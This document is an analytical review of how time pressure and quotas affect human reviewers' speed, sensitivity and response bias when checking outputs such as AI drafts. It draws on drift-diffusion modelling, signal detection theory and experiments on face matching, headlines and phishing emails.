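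*Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* sets out at least two explanations for a lower drift rate. One, proposed by Rae and colleagues, is that the quality of evidence improves during a single decision, in the same way whether or not the person is hurrying. If so, someone who stops early has seen only the poorer evidence. Suppose a reviewer's drift rate is 0.25 in the first minute, while they work out what a code change is for, and 0.5 after that. Their average drift is 0.25 if the review ends within a minute and about 0.42 if it lasts three minutes. Someone fitting a model with constant drift would conclude that hurrying had impaired the reviewer, when the reviewer had only stopped sooner.

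The other explanation is that hurrying uses up attention. A person who keeps checking the time has less attention left for the item, which would impair the review from the start.

The effect on drift does not always appear. *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia* tested people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers, using a model in which every parameter could vary with the instructions. Speed instructions lowered the boundary but had no clear effect on drift, although the range of plausible values was wide enough to include a moderate change. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* provides stronger evidence of no effect, because its data were about 14 times more likely if instructions did not affect drift than if they did. The children raised their boundaries and had longer non-decision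 times when told to be accurate.

The most consistent finding is that time pressure lowers the boundary, but pressure can also make the boundary fall during a decision, shorten non-decision time and, in some tasks, reduce the estimated drift rate. Most of the work on drift concerns instructions, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of hard limits or quotas.

How to help a hurried reviewer depends on why the drift rate is lower. If it is lower only because the evidence improves with time, a reviewer who is allowed to continue will recover the lost accuracy. If the clock is distracting the reviewer, being careful won't fully compensate, because a lower drift rate makes decisions both slower and less accurate at any given boundary.

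### How much time is a decision worth?

More errors are not necessarily a reason to slow down, since a faster reviewer also gets through more items. Reward rate captures this trade-off. It is the net value of a person's decisions per unit of time. If a correct decision is worth one unit and an error costs q units,

reward rate = (1 − error rate − q × error rate) / (mean decision time + time between items)

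The table applies this formula to the reviewer with a drift rate of 0.5, assuming one minute between items. The last column sets q at 2, so each error cancels two correct decisions.

| Boundary, A | Errors | Mean decision time (minutes) | Correct decisions per minute | Net value per minute if q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 44% | 0.06 | 0.53 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 1.8 | 14% | 2.58 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
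| 2 | 12% | 3.05 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 5% | 5.43 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Halving the boundary from 2 to 1 raises the number of correct decisions per minute from 0.22 to 0.38. However, if each error cancels the value of two correct decisions, the same change lowers the net value from 0.16 to 0.10 per minute.

When errors carry no penalty (q = 0), the best boundary is about 0.24. The reviewer then spends less than four seconds on each output and is wrong 44% of the time. This is hardly better than guessing at random, which would give 0.50 correct decisions per minute. When q is 2, the best boundary is about 1.8, and guessing would lose half a unit per minute.

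The best boundary also depends on the time between items. If each output takes ten minutes to set up, the best boundary when errors carry no penalty rises from 0.24 to about 1.5, because hurrying now saves only a small part of the total time. When errors carry no penalty and an item is nearly impossible to judge, the best policy is to guess at once and move on. But when the penalty for an error is larger than the reward for a correct decision, *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010) shows that people should never exceed a certain error rate, however hard the items are and however long it takes to do better. For q = 2, that rate is about 21%.

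These calculations assume that wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections are equally harmful, which is unlikely in real reviews. The main practical difficulty is that q is seldom known. Someone who sets a quota without estimating q still chooses a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but cannot know whether it is a good one.

### Do people choose the best trade-off?

In laboratory tasks, people tend to answer too slowly. In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2009) paid participants one cent for each correct answer and charged nothing for errors. Twenty people judged moving dots, and another 60 judged whether more or less than half of a grid contained asterisks. Each block lasted a fixed number of minutes, so people who answered faster had more chances to earn. The researchers varied the delay between items from half a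 second to two seconds.

The participants correctly took more care when the delays were longer, but their boundaries were generally higher than the ones that would have earned the most. Only the top 30–50% of earners behaved as the theory predicted.

Practice brings people closer to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. Balci and colleagues trained 17 people on the dot task for 13 to 15 daily sessions, paying two cents for each correct answer. The participants were too slow at first, but they became quicker with no reliable change in accuracy. Their performance levelled off after about five sessions, when they were close to the best possible speed for the three clearest levels of motion. They remained too slow when the motion was very faint or absent, although guessing at once would have earned them more. Most seemed to use a single boundary for all but the faintest motion, which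 reduced their earnings very little.

Balci and colleagues consider two reasons for the excess caution. People may value being right for its own sake, as if each error carried a penalty that the experimenters had not imposed. This preference explained much of the early behaviour and faded with practice. People may also be unsure how long the delays are and so set a high boundary, because setting it too high loses less reward than setting it too low by the same amount. In the last column of the table, the best boundary is 1.8. A boundary 0.8 higher would earn 0.14 per minute, while one 0.8 lower would earn 0.10.

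Other experiments confirm that people respond to incentives. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger penalties for errors raised the boundary, while larger rewards lowered it and increased the drift rate. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found that people combining information from several senses achieved nearly optimal reward rates. But *Of monkeys and men* notes that the tests of reward rate by Bogacz, Balci and their colleagues assumed constant boundaries. It is therefore unclear how close people come to the best reward rate possible with a changing boundary.

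The closest laboratory evidence on quotas comes from *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025). It compared students who had to complete 40 judgements per block at their own pace with students who had 60 seconds to complete as many as they could. Across three experiments, with 341 students in the final analysis, every group was more cautious than the best reward rate required, but moved closer to that rate over time.

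In the first two experiments, students with a fixed number of items balanced speed and accuracy at least as well as those with a fixed time. In the third, students with a fixed time came somewhat closer to the best balance. The researchers had told these students to ignore their errors and had removed an extra delay that followed each error. Instructions and the penalty for errors may therefore matter more than whether the number of items or the time is fixed. A workplace quota fixes both the number of items and the time, which neither arrangement did.

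Reviewers may still be too hasty, even though participants in these experiments were too cautious. Most of the participants learned within a second or so whether each answer was right. Someone who approves a bad AI output may not find out for months, if ever, while the time spent on a careful review is obvious immediately. A reviewer who learns from that kind of feedback could easily end up with a boundary that is too low.

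## How can a shifted criterion be told apart from lost sensitivity?

Suppose a reviewer normally rejects 84% of bad outputs, but only 69% when a manager imposes a time limit. The reviewer may have become more willing to approve, or worse at telling bad outputs from good ones. The drop in the hit rate fits both explanations equally well, but the false-alarm rate can distinguish them.

A criterion shift towards approving moves the reviewer down the same ROC curve, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both fall. If sensitivity drops, the reviewer's answers depend less on output quality, so the two rates move closer together. The table starts from a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, and its last column assumes that 5% of outputs are bad.

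| Change | d′ | c | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Criterion moves towards approving | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 90% |
| Sensitivity falls | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 67% |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 82% |

A team that tested this reviewer only with planted faults would see 69% of them caught, whether the criterion had shifted or sensitivity had fallen. The overall approval rate would distinguish the two, because it would rise to 90% if the criterion had shifted and fall to 67% if sensitivity had fallen. The claim that hurried reviewers approve by default is about the criterion, so a rise in missed faults is not enough to support it.

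In the bottom row, the hit rate drops to 50% while the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, and c changes as well as d′. This can happen without the reviewer becoming more lenient. The reviewer's line stays one standard deviation above the mean of the good outputs, but bad outputs now look less bad. The midpoint between the two means has therefore moved down, which leaves the line on the approving side of it. A higher c therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer has deliberately relaxed their standards.

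### Enough known items of both kinds

Planted faults, such as a harmful command slipped into a coding tool's queue, let an evaluator measure the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. To measure false alarms, someone also has to check which of the other outputs are good, because a reviewer who seems to raise a false alarm may have correctly rejected an output with a fault that nobody else had noticed. The outputs should be equally difficult with and without the time limit, so experimenters usually rotate the same items between conditions.

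The number of bad outputs is often the main constraint. For the drop from 84% to 69% to be twice its standard error, a single reviewer would have to judge about 62 bad outputs with the time limit and another 62 without it, which means about 2,500 reviews if 5% of the queue is bad. Small numbers also make a finding of no effect hard to interpret. In a phishing experiment by Russello, Lottridge and colleagues (2024), 26 people managed 45 emails each, four of which were phishing attempts. People under a high workload spent half as long reading, but the researchers found no main effect of workload on clicks. With only 104 phishing emails across all participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

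A hit or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1 is also a problem because its z-score is infinite. Such rates are common when there are few bad items. A reviewer who catches 60% of bad outputs in the long run, but sees only three, has a 28% chance of catching all or none of them.

The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count in the table of outcomes, as Dillon, Belleau and colleagues (2024) do in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression*. Three hits out of three then become 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%, which has a z-score of 1.15.

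The correction makes the calculation possible, but it cannot make up for missing data. If the reviewer catches two of the three bad outputs instead of all three, that one answer lowers d′ by 0.83 and raises c by 0.42. An uneven mix of items also distorts c. If a reviewer judges 3 bad outputs and 37 good ones without a mistake, the corrected c is 0.54, which looks like a clear lean towards approving. Comparing c between two conditions with the same mix of items is therefore safer than testing whether c differs from zero.

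Another option is to fit one model to everyone's answers at once, as Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) did in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. Their model estimates sensitivity and bias for the whole group, while allowing for differences in how readily people say "true" and in how believable the headlines are. This method doesn't require calculating a z-score for each person, so a participant with a perfect score causes no difficulty.

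### What decision times add

Hit and false-alarm rates can show that a reviewer leans towards approving, but not how the lean arises. In the drift-diffusion model, the starting point may be closer to the approval boundary, or a bias δ in the drift may push the total towards approval throughout the review. With this bias, the total drifts at v + δ for a good output and at −v + δ for a bad one.

A shifted starting point and a drift bias can produce the same hit and false-alarm rates. The reviewer in the earlier examples has a drift rate of 0.5, noise of 1 and boundaries at 2 and −2. Moving the starting point to 0.5 or adding a drift bias of about 0.17 raises the share of bad outputs approved from 12% to 21% and lowers the share of good outputs rejected from 12% to 6.5%. Either way, c rises from 0 to about 0.35 and d′ hardly changes. The two mechanisms can be distinguished only by sorting the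 decisions by how long they took.

| Share of bad outputs approved | All decisions | Decisions at 1 minute | Decisions at 3 minutes | Decisions at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Starting point closer to "approve" | 21% | 38% | 14% | 12% |
| Drift biased towards "approve" | 21% | 21% | 21% | 21% |

A head start strongly affects quick decisions, since the total has only a short way to go. In a long review, the total wanders so much that its starting position no longer matters. A drift bias acts throughout the review, so it affects slow decisions as much as quick ones.

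White and Poldrack (2014), in *Decomposing Bias in Different Types of Simple Decisions*, distinguish "response bias", a bias in preparing the answer, from "stimulus bias", a bias in processing the item. They induced each one separately in both a perceptual task and a memory task, and could tell them apart by their time course or by fitting a diffusion model.

Biases in the starting point and in the drift seem to arise in different circumstances. Leite and Ratcliff (2011), in *What cognitive processes drive response biases*, had people judge whether a display contained a low or a high number of items. When one kind of display was more common, the starting point moved towards the more common answer. When the researchers changed the cutoff between "low" and "high", the drift changed instead. By analogy, a reviewer who expects few bad outputs would start closer to "approve", while one whose employer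 relaxes the definition of a bad output would have a drift biased towards "approve".

Results from the reward task used by Dillon and colleagues show the pattern expected from a shifted starting point. Adults with depression saw a cartoon face for half a second, with a mouth that appeared for a tenth of a second, and had to say whether the mouth was short or long. The two lengths differed by only 1.5 millimetres. Correct answers for one length earned money three times as often as correct answers for the other, so most participants came to favour the answer that was rewarded more often.

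Dillon and colleagues compared the fastest 30% of each person's answers with the rest. The lean toward the better-paid answer was strong in the fast answers and much weaker in the slow ones. In the fitted diffusion model, the starting point was the only parameter that reliably predicted how far a person leaned, while the drift rate and the boundary predicted how well the person could tell the two mouths apart. The researchers found the same results in two sessions about three weeks apart, with 49 and 44 usable data sets, and had seen the same dependence on speed in two earlier studies. Total earnings were related to how well people told the mouths apart but not to how far they leaned.

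Two other experiments limit what anyone can infer from such patterns. In Ngo and Donkin (2019), *The effect of stimulus presentation time on bias*, people judged whether a grid contained more black or more white circles after seeing it for between 0 and 200 milliseconds. When two thirds of the grids in a block were mostly black, the starting point moved towards "black", as expected. The drift also moved towards "black", even when the grid was mostly white, and especially when it was visible for less than about 70 milliseconds. Expecting one answer to be more common therefore affected both parameters.

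A drift bias also doesn't show that a person perceives the item differently. Chen and Rahnev, in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, showed 85 people plainly legible numbers and asked which of two overlapping ranges each one had come from. Cues beforehand indicated that one range was more likely or would pay more. The cues could not have changed how a number such as 138 looked, yet they produced the signatures, including a drift bias, that other researchers had treated as evidence of altered perception. A reviewer with a biased drift may be reading the output differently, or may be reading it accurately and giving more weight to the points in its favour.

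Sorting decisions by speed also makes the shortage of bad items worse. If a test contains 50 bad outputs, only about 15 of them will be among the fastest 30% of decisions.

### Matching faces against the clock

Face matching is a useful test case because it resembles approving and rejecting. A passport officer who decides that a traveller matches the passport photograph lets the traveller through, so "same" is the approving answer and a mismatched pair of faces is the bad item. Answering "different" is a hit if the pair is mismatched and a false alarm if it matches.

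In the first experiment in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) tested 80 students on 200 pairs of faces. Each pair combined a student ID photograph with a high-quality portrait, and in matching pairs the two were taken at least three months apart. Only 15 pairs were mismatches. The students knew that mismatches would be less common than matches, but not how rare.

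The students worked through five blocks of 40 pairs, each with an average time target of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. Displays showed how many pairs remained and whether the student was on schedule. The target worked like a quota, applying only to the average for the block. It became tighter from block to block for some students and looser for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of hurrying from the effect of having done the task for a while.

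Hurrying reduced sensitivity. The students had a lower d′ with targets of 4 and 2 seconds than with a target of 10. The criterion did not differ reliably between the time targets. It did lean towards "same" at every target except 10 seconds, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small effect of pressure on the criterion. (Fysh and Bindemann record this lean as a negative criterion, which corresponds to a positive c when mismatches are the signal.)

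Time spent on the task had a different and larger effect. Between the first block and the last, the hit rate (the share of mismatches that students identified) fell from 74% to 53%. The share of genuine pairs they accepted rose from 66% to 81%, so the false-alarm rate also fell, from 34% to 19%. Calculated from these averages, d′ was 1.06 in the first block and 0.95 in the last, and Fysh and Bindemann found no reliable change in it. Over the same period, c went from −0.12, a slight lean towards "different", to 0.40, a clear lean towards "same".

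The students missed many more impostors, but their overall share of correct answers rose from about 67% to about 79% because 92.5% of the pairs were genuine. An evaluator who looked only at that share would have thought the students were improving.

The second experiment used 60 new students, four blocks of 50 pairs and targets of 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds. The researchers made the pressure more noticeable by halving the pause between pairs and telling students who fell behind to speed up. Each block had four mismatches instead of three.

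This time the criterion moved too. The students showed no reliable lean at 8 or 6 seconds but leaned towards "same" at 4 and 2 seconds, and the difference between 6 and 4 seconds was reliable. Sensitivity was also lower at 4 seconds than at 6. Accuracy on mismatches fell to 54% under the two tight targets, while accuracy on genuine pairs did not change reliably. This is the combined pattern in the bottom row of the first table, in which hits fall and false alarms stay about the same. A drop in sensitivity with a fixed line could produce this pattern, so the hurried students did not necessarily lower their standards.

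It is unclear why pressure affected the criterion in one experiment but not the other. The prompts to go faster may have mattered, or the extra mismatches may have made the effect easier to detect. The results are also closer than they seem, because the first experiment found a similar lean under pressure but could not show that it varied with the target. With only three or four mismatches per person in each block, neither experiment could measure a modest shift precisely.

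In the second experiment, the students again became more inclined to answer "same" over successive blocks. Accuracy on genuine pairs rose from 67% to 76%, accuracy on mismatches fell from 63% to 54%, and d′ did not change reliably. The fall on mismatches was not reliable by itself, but the change in the criterion was. The criterion may have changed because the students gradually learned how rare mismatches were, but an earlier study found the same change when mismatches were not rare.

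That study, *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), used equal numbers of matches and mismatches. In its first experiment, 20 students had a target time per pair that fell from 10 to 2 seconds, and another 20 had one that rose from 2 to 10 seconds. Both groups had a lower d′ at the 2-second target than at some of the longer ones. However, they leaned reliably towards "same" only in the last block, which had the shortest target for one group and the longest for the other. The lean therefore followed the time spent on the task rather than the time available for each pair.

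The second experiment gave each of 60 students a fixed time target of 4, 2 or 1 second. Sensitivity was lower at 1 second than at 2 or 4, and overall accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 85% at the longer targets. The time target had no overall effect on the criterion. The lean towards "same" grew over the blocks at 4 and 2 seconds, but not at 1 second. Bindemann and colleagues suggest that generally poor performance at 1 second may have hidden this growth.

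The cause of this growing lean is unknown. The lean matters for field data because reviewers may also speed up during a shift. In both of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, students answered faster in the last block than in some of the earlier ones. If a company's logs showed that the quickest decisions were also the most lenient, this might be because many of them came late in a shift rather than because speed itself makes people lenient. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to compare quick and slow decisions made at the same point in the shift.

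In both of Fysh and Bindemann's experiments, correct "same" answers came faster than correct "different" ones. A starting point closer to "same" would have that effect, but so would a drift biased towards "same", or genuine pairs that were easier to recognise.

Time pressure had small effects throughout. Fysh and Bindemann attribute 7 more errors per hundred decisions in one experiment, and 5 in the other, to the 4-second target. But the looser targets hardly restricted the students, who took only about 3 seconds on average even when they had 8, so the experiments mostly compare fast work with slightly faster work. Using students may be less of a weakness than it seems, since earlier research that Fysh and Bindemann cite found that passport officers were no more accurate.

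### Headlines and phishing emails

Judging whether a news headline is true takes more reading and background knowledge than matching faces, so it is somewhat closer to checking an AI's written output. Answering "true" counts as approving, and a false headline is the bad item. Sultan and colleagues showed 760 Americans 16 true and 16 false headlines in the format of a Facebook post. About half the participants had 6 seconds to judge each headline or lose the bonus for it, and the others had no limit. The median answer took 6.9 seconds in a pilot study without a limit, so the time pressure was moderate.

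For headlines that people did not recognise, the time limit reduced d′ from 1.44 to 1.17 but did not detectably change the criterion, which was −0.39 without the limit and −0.34 with it. These estimates imply that the hit rate for a typical headline of this kind fell from about 87% to 82%, while the false-alarm rate rose from about 37% to 40%. The two rates moved closer together, which indicates lost sensitivity.

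People in both groups leaned towards "false", so they showed no general tendency to believe what they read. Without a time limit, recognising a headline moved the criterion by 1.50 towards "true", far more than the 0.05 change from the limit itself. Recognition had slightly less influence under the time limit.

In an earlier experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, which Sultan and colleagues describe, participants first judged headlines within 7 seconds while doing a distracting task, and then could reconsider without the time limit or the task. Reconsidering made them believe fewer false headlines but not more true ones, so the change was mainly in the hit rate. Because the time limit and the task were imposed together, the experiment can't show which caused the extra belief in false headlines.

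A field study found a similar asymmetry. In Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, 110 people rated news items on their phones three times a day for two weeks. The items came from live news feeds, and an AI model rewrote some of them to include false information. Sometimes the item disappeared after 7 seconds, but people always had unlimited time to rate its accuracy.

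When reading time was limited, people rated false items 0.22 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their ratings of true items did not change reliably. The gap between true and false items narrowed by about a quarter, from 1.09 to 0.82 points, so people became worse at distinguishing them. The ratings do not give a d′ or a c, because nobody had to accept or reject anything. A reader who accepted every item above a fixed rating would, when hurried, accept more false items and about as many true ones. Shevchenko and colleagues limited reading time but not thinking time, which suggests that missing information can be enough to impair judgement even when people can deliberate afterwards.

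Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, asked 224 university students and staff to judge 18 legitimate emails and 18 phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal information. Some had five minutes for the whole set, and the others worked at their own pace, taking about 10 to 15 minutes. The time-limited group had a d′ of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for the others. Jones and colleagues do not report the criterion, so their result doesn't show whether time pressure also made people more trusting.

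Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, measured both sensitivity and bias. They ran two email-sorting experiments with 191 people each, under high or low time pressure. Participants in one experiment did not know that the study was about phishing, while those in the other knew how common the phishing emails would be. Sensitivity was higher under low time pressure. Bias depended instead on how many suspicious features each email contained.

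Time pressure therefore lowers sensitivity fairly reliably in these tasks, though usually modestly. It shifts the criterion only sometimes. Among the experiments that report both sensitivity and criterion, only Fysh and Bindemann's second found a clear shift towards approving under pressure. The usual pattern fits lowered boundaries better than a growing readiness to approve.

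## Why does less evidence push a reviewer towards the default answer?

Most reviewers expect most of the outputs they see to be good. A hurried reviewer who has learned little from reading an output still has that expectation, and may have nothing else to go on. Haste can therefore increase approvals even though lowering the boundary, by itself, makes both kinds of error more common. Unequal costs can have a similar effect, since a reviewer without much evidence does best to choose whichever answer is cheaper if it turns out to be wrong. Some psychologists have also proposed that people believe whatever they read until they have had time to doubt it. (Approvals can rise because a search for faults ended early, too, but that does not require any lean.)

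### A head start for the likelier answer

Let Π be the share of outputs that are good. Before the reviewer reads an output, the odds that it is good are Π/(1−Π), or 7 to 3 if 70% of outputs are good. Moving the running total from its starting point x₀ to x multiplies these odds by exp(2v(x − x₀)/s²).

A reviewer who wants to be equally sure of both answers should approve when the odds that the output is good reach a certain level, and reject when the odds that it is bad reach the same level. The starting point must then satisfy

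(Π/(1−Π)) × exp(2v(A − x₀)/s²) = ((1−Π)/Π) × exp(2v(A + x₀)/s²)

and solving for x₀ gives

x₀ = (s²/2v) × ln(Π/(1−Π))

Bogacz and colleagues credit this result to Edwards (1965). It gives the shortest average decision time for any chosen error rate. When half of the outputs are good, the logarithm is zero and the reviewer starts in the middle. The head start is larger when good outputs are more common. It is also larger when the drift rate is lower, because weak evidence should count for less against what the reviewer already believes.

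For the reviewer in the earlier examples, with v = 0.5 and s = 1, a queue in which 70% of outputs are good gives a starting point of 0.85. The table shows what happens if this reviewer lowers the boundary but keeps that starting point.

| Boundary, A | Bad outputs approved | Good outputs rejected | Approved overall | Errors | Mean decision time (minutes) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
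| 2 | 30% | 4.0% | 76% | 12% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.6% | 93% | 27% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 or less | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 | – | – |

With the boundary at 2, the head start shortens the average review from 3.0 minutes to 2.4, and the error rate stays at the 12% an unbiased reviewer would have.

Halving the boundary from 2 to 1 raises the share of bad outputs approved from 30% to 84%. At 2, the total has to move 1.15 to reach approval and 2.85 to reach rejection, about two and a half times as far. At 1, those distances are 0.15 and 1.85, so rejection is about twelve times as far away as approval, and a small random fluctuation is enough to trigger approval. An unbiased reviewer who halved the boundary on the same queue would approve fewer outputs, 59% instead of 65%.

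Lowering the boundary causes both the fall in d′ and the rise in c, since the reviewer's skill and beliefs about the queue have not changed. A reviewer whose drift rate halved, perhaps through tiredness, would show the same change in hit and false-alarm rates if they knew it had halved and adjusted their starting point to match.

If the boundary is 0.85 or less, the reviewer approves without looking, because a boundary of 0.85 requires 70% confidence and the reviewer is already 70% confident before opening the output. If 95% of outputs are good, the best starting point is 2.94, so even a reviewer with a boundary of 2, who was careful in the earlier examples, approves immediately.

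Approving immediately can also be the best policy for a reviewer who is free to choose the boundary. Bogacz and colleagues calculate when reading adds nothing to the rate of correct decisions, assuming that errors carry no penalty. For this reviewer, their formula implies that reading is not worthwhile if the next output arrives within about 5 minutes when 70% of outputs are good, or within about 47 minutes when 95% are good. The reviewer makes correct decisions faster by moving on to the next output, which is probably good as well. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that errors carry no penalty, which could rarely be justified in real reviews.

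### Do people use the head start?

The jump from 30% to 84% assumes that the reviewer keeps the full head start after lowering the boundary. If a manager sets the boundary and the reviewer only wants to minimize errors, the best head start is half as large, a result Bogacz and colleagues attribute to Link (1975). Halving the boundary would then have a much weaker effect in the same direction, raising the share of bad outputs approved from 19% to 49% and overall approvals from 71% to 76%.

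Bogacz and colleagues compared the two formulas with data from three experiments in which one answer was more often correct. People's starting points were closer to the full head start in all three, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Some physiological evidence also suggests that the lean exists before any evidence arrives. Platt and Glimcher found that monkeys' neurons associated with one of two answers were more active just before each trial when that answer was more likely to be correct.

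A biased starting point affects quick decisions far more than slow ones, so its effect should fade in a long review. But if outputs vary in difficulty, the best policy also biases the drift towards the more likely answer, because a long review usually means the output is hard, and prior belief should count for more on hard outputs. People seem to adjust in this way. Bogacz and colleagues describe an experiment on pairs of letters in which a shift in the starting point was enough to explain the effect of unequal frequencies. Explaining another experiment, which mixed easy and hard items, also required a change in drift. Real review queues usually mix easy and hard outputs, so a reviewer's expectation that outputs are good may influence long reviews too.

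Reviewers also have to estimate Π from experience. The recent sequence of items affects people's decisions even when they know the order is random, and the effect resembles a shift in the starting point. A long run of good outputs could therefore move a reviewer closer to approval, even though the next output is as likely to be bad as before.

Prior belief may help explain why time pressure shifted the criterion in some experiments and not in others. Neither Sultan and colleagues nor Bindemann and colleagues found an overall shift. Both used equal numbers of good and bad items, so participants had no likelier answer to fall back on. The shift was clearest in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, where only 8% of the pairs were mismatches. But mismatches were about as rare in their first experiment, where the shift was less clear, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

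### The best criterion when one error costs more

The same argument works in signal detection theory, where it is easier to include the costs of errors. Suppose an output's apparent badness is x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two distributions. Impressions of that strength are exp(d′x) times as common among bad outputs as among good ones. The reviewer should reject when this ratio is larger than

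β = (odds that an output is good) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and the best criterion is the point where the two are equal:

c = ln(β) / d′

Since d′ is in the denominator, lower sensitivity moves the best criterion further from the middle. If 5% of outputs are bad, the odds that an output is good are 19 to 1. If a miss is also five times as harmful as a false alarm, β is 19/5, or 3.8. The table compares this case with one in which a miss is 50 times as harmful.

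| d′ | Best c (misses cost 5×) | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | Best c (misses cost 50×) | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 44% | 5% | −0.65 | 92% | 46% |
| 1 | 1.34 | 20% | 3% | −0.97 | 93% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 0.8% | 0.2% | −1.94 | 99% | 95% |

If approving a bad output is five times as bad as rejecting a good one, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should catch 44% of the bad outputs, and one with a d′ of 0.5 should catch under 1%. The reviewer in the examples has a d′ of 1.5 with a fixed reading time of two and a quarter minutes, and a d′ of 0.5 with 15 seconds. With 15 seconds, the reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones to some extent, but hardly any output looks bad enough to outweigh the 19 to 1 odds that it is good.

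At that point the review is almost worthless. Suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as five. Approving 1,000 outputs unread would let through 50 bad ones, a loss of 250 units. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 reduces the loss to about 187 units, while one with a d′ of 0.5 reduces it by less than one unit, before counting the time spent reviewing.

In the right half of the table, the default is rejection. When misses are 50 times as bad as false alarms, a reviewer who loses sensitivity should reject more, and at a d′ of 0.5 should reject almost everything. If 5% of outputs are bad, the default changes from approval to rejection once a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Time pressure therefore pushes a reviewer towards whichever answer would be better if they had to decide without reading, which is not always approval.

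In the drift-diffusion model, unequal rewards shift the best starting point in much the same way as unequal frequencies do. According to simulations by Bogacz and colleagues, the best shift for unequal rewards depends on the time between items. It is as large as the shift for frequencies in the same ratio when the gaps between items are short, and about half as large when they are long.

### People lean less than they should

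*Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Gao, Tortell and McClelland, 2011) tested whether people rely more on the better-paid answer when they have less evidence. Five participants learned which answer would earn more if correct, then judged whether a still image was shifted slightly to the left or right. A cue to answer came at most 2 seconds after the image appeared, and participants then had 250 milliseconds to respond.

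At the shortest delays, the participants could not tell the two kinds of image apart, so they would have earned most by always choosing the better-paid answer. Four of the five leaned most strongly towards that answer at short delays, but they still chose the other answer on some trials where they had seen nothing useful. They leaned less as their sensitivity improved, and at long delays their criterion was close to optimal. The fifth participant showed almost no lean at any delay.

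Gao and colleagues compared three ways the reward could enter the decision. A shift in the starting point reproduced the pattern over time, but a constant push throughout the trial and a fixed adjustment at the end did not.

*Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* reports a related experiment in which three monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and earned more juice for correctly identifying one direction than the other. They favoured the direction that earned more juice, especially when the motion was faint, and this bias often shrank as their sensitivity improved with practice. Two of the three were more biased than the best policy required, but all three still earned about 98% of the maximum they could have earned by adjusting their biases.

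The direction of the effect is therefore well supported in simple tasks, but its size is not. People in the 15-second reviewer's position would probably catch more than 1% of bad outputs, because they would rely on the default less than is optimal under the formula. They would also reject too many good outputs.

### Rejection takes effort

A reviewer who approves an output is usually finished with it. One who rejects it may have to explain the decision, argue with whoever submitted the output and then review a second version. This effort comes with every rejection, including the correct ones, so it makes a false alarm more costly and a hit less valuable. If each rejection takes e units of effort, the formula becomes

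β = (odds that an output is good) × (cost of a false alarm + e) / (cost of a miss − e)

In the example where 5% of outputs are bad and a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, adding one unit of effort per rejection raises β from 3.8 to 9.5. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should then catch 23% of bad outputs instead of 44%. If the effort of rejecting is as great as the harm of a miss, the reviewer should never reject, however bad the output looks.

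Checking takes effort as well, and sometimes it is better not to start. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks AI drafts. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, while missing it costs M minutes of work later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly the error rate divided by κ, and each error found saves M − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

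error rate > κ / (M − R)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it wastes 600, the break-even error rate is 0.85% of drafts. Above that rate, the more common errors are, the longer the worker should check. At an error rate of 10%, for example, the best checking time is about 12 minutes.

As long as the AI's error rate is above the break-even point, a worker who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, however often the AI is wrong. A better AI reduces the time spent checking but not the number of errors that get through. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how the chance of finding an error grows with time, and it changes somewhat if the worker stops at the first error.

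Lijo tested parts of the model using a version of Anthropic's Claude as the reviewer. Claude received short financial briefs with nine figures each, and the experimenter had planted one wrong figure in some of them. Under the instructions, looking up the source of one figure counted as 3 minutes, and letting an error through counted as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of briefs contain an error.

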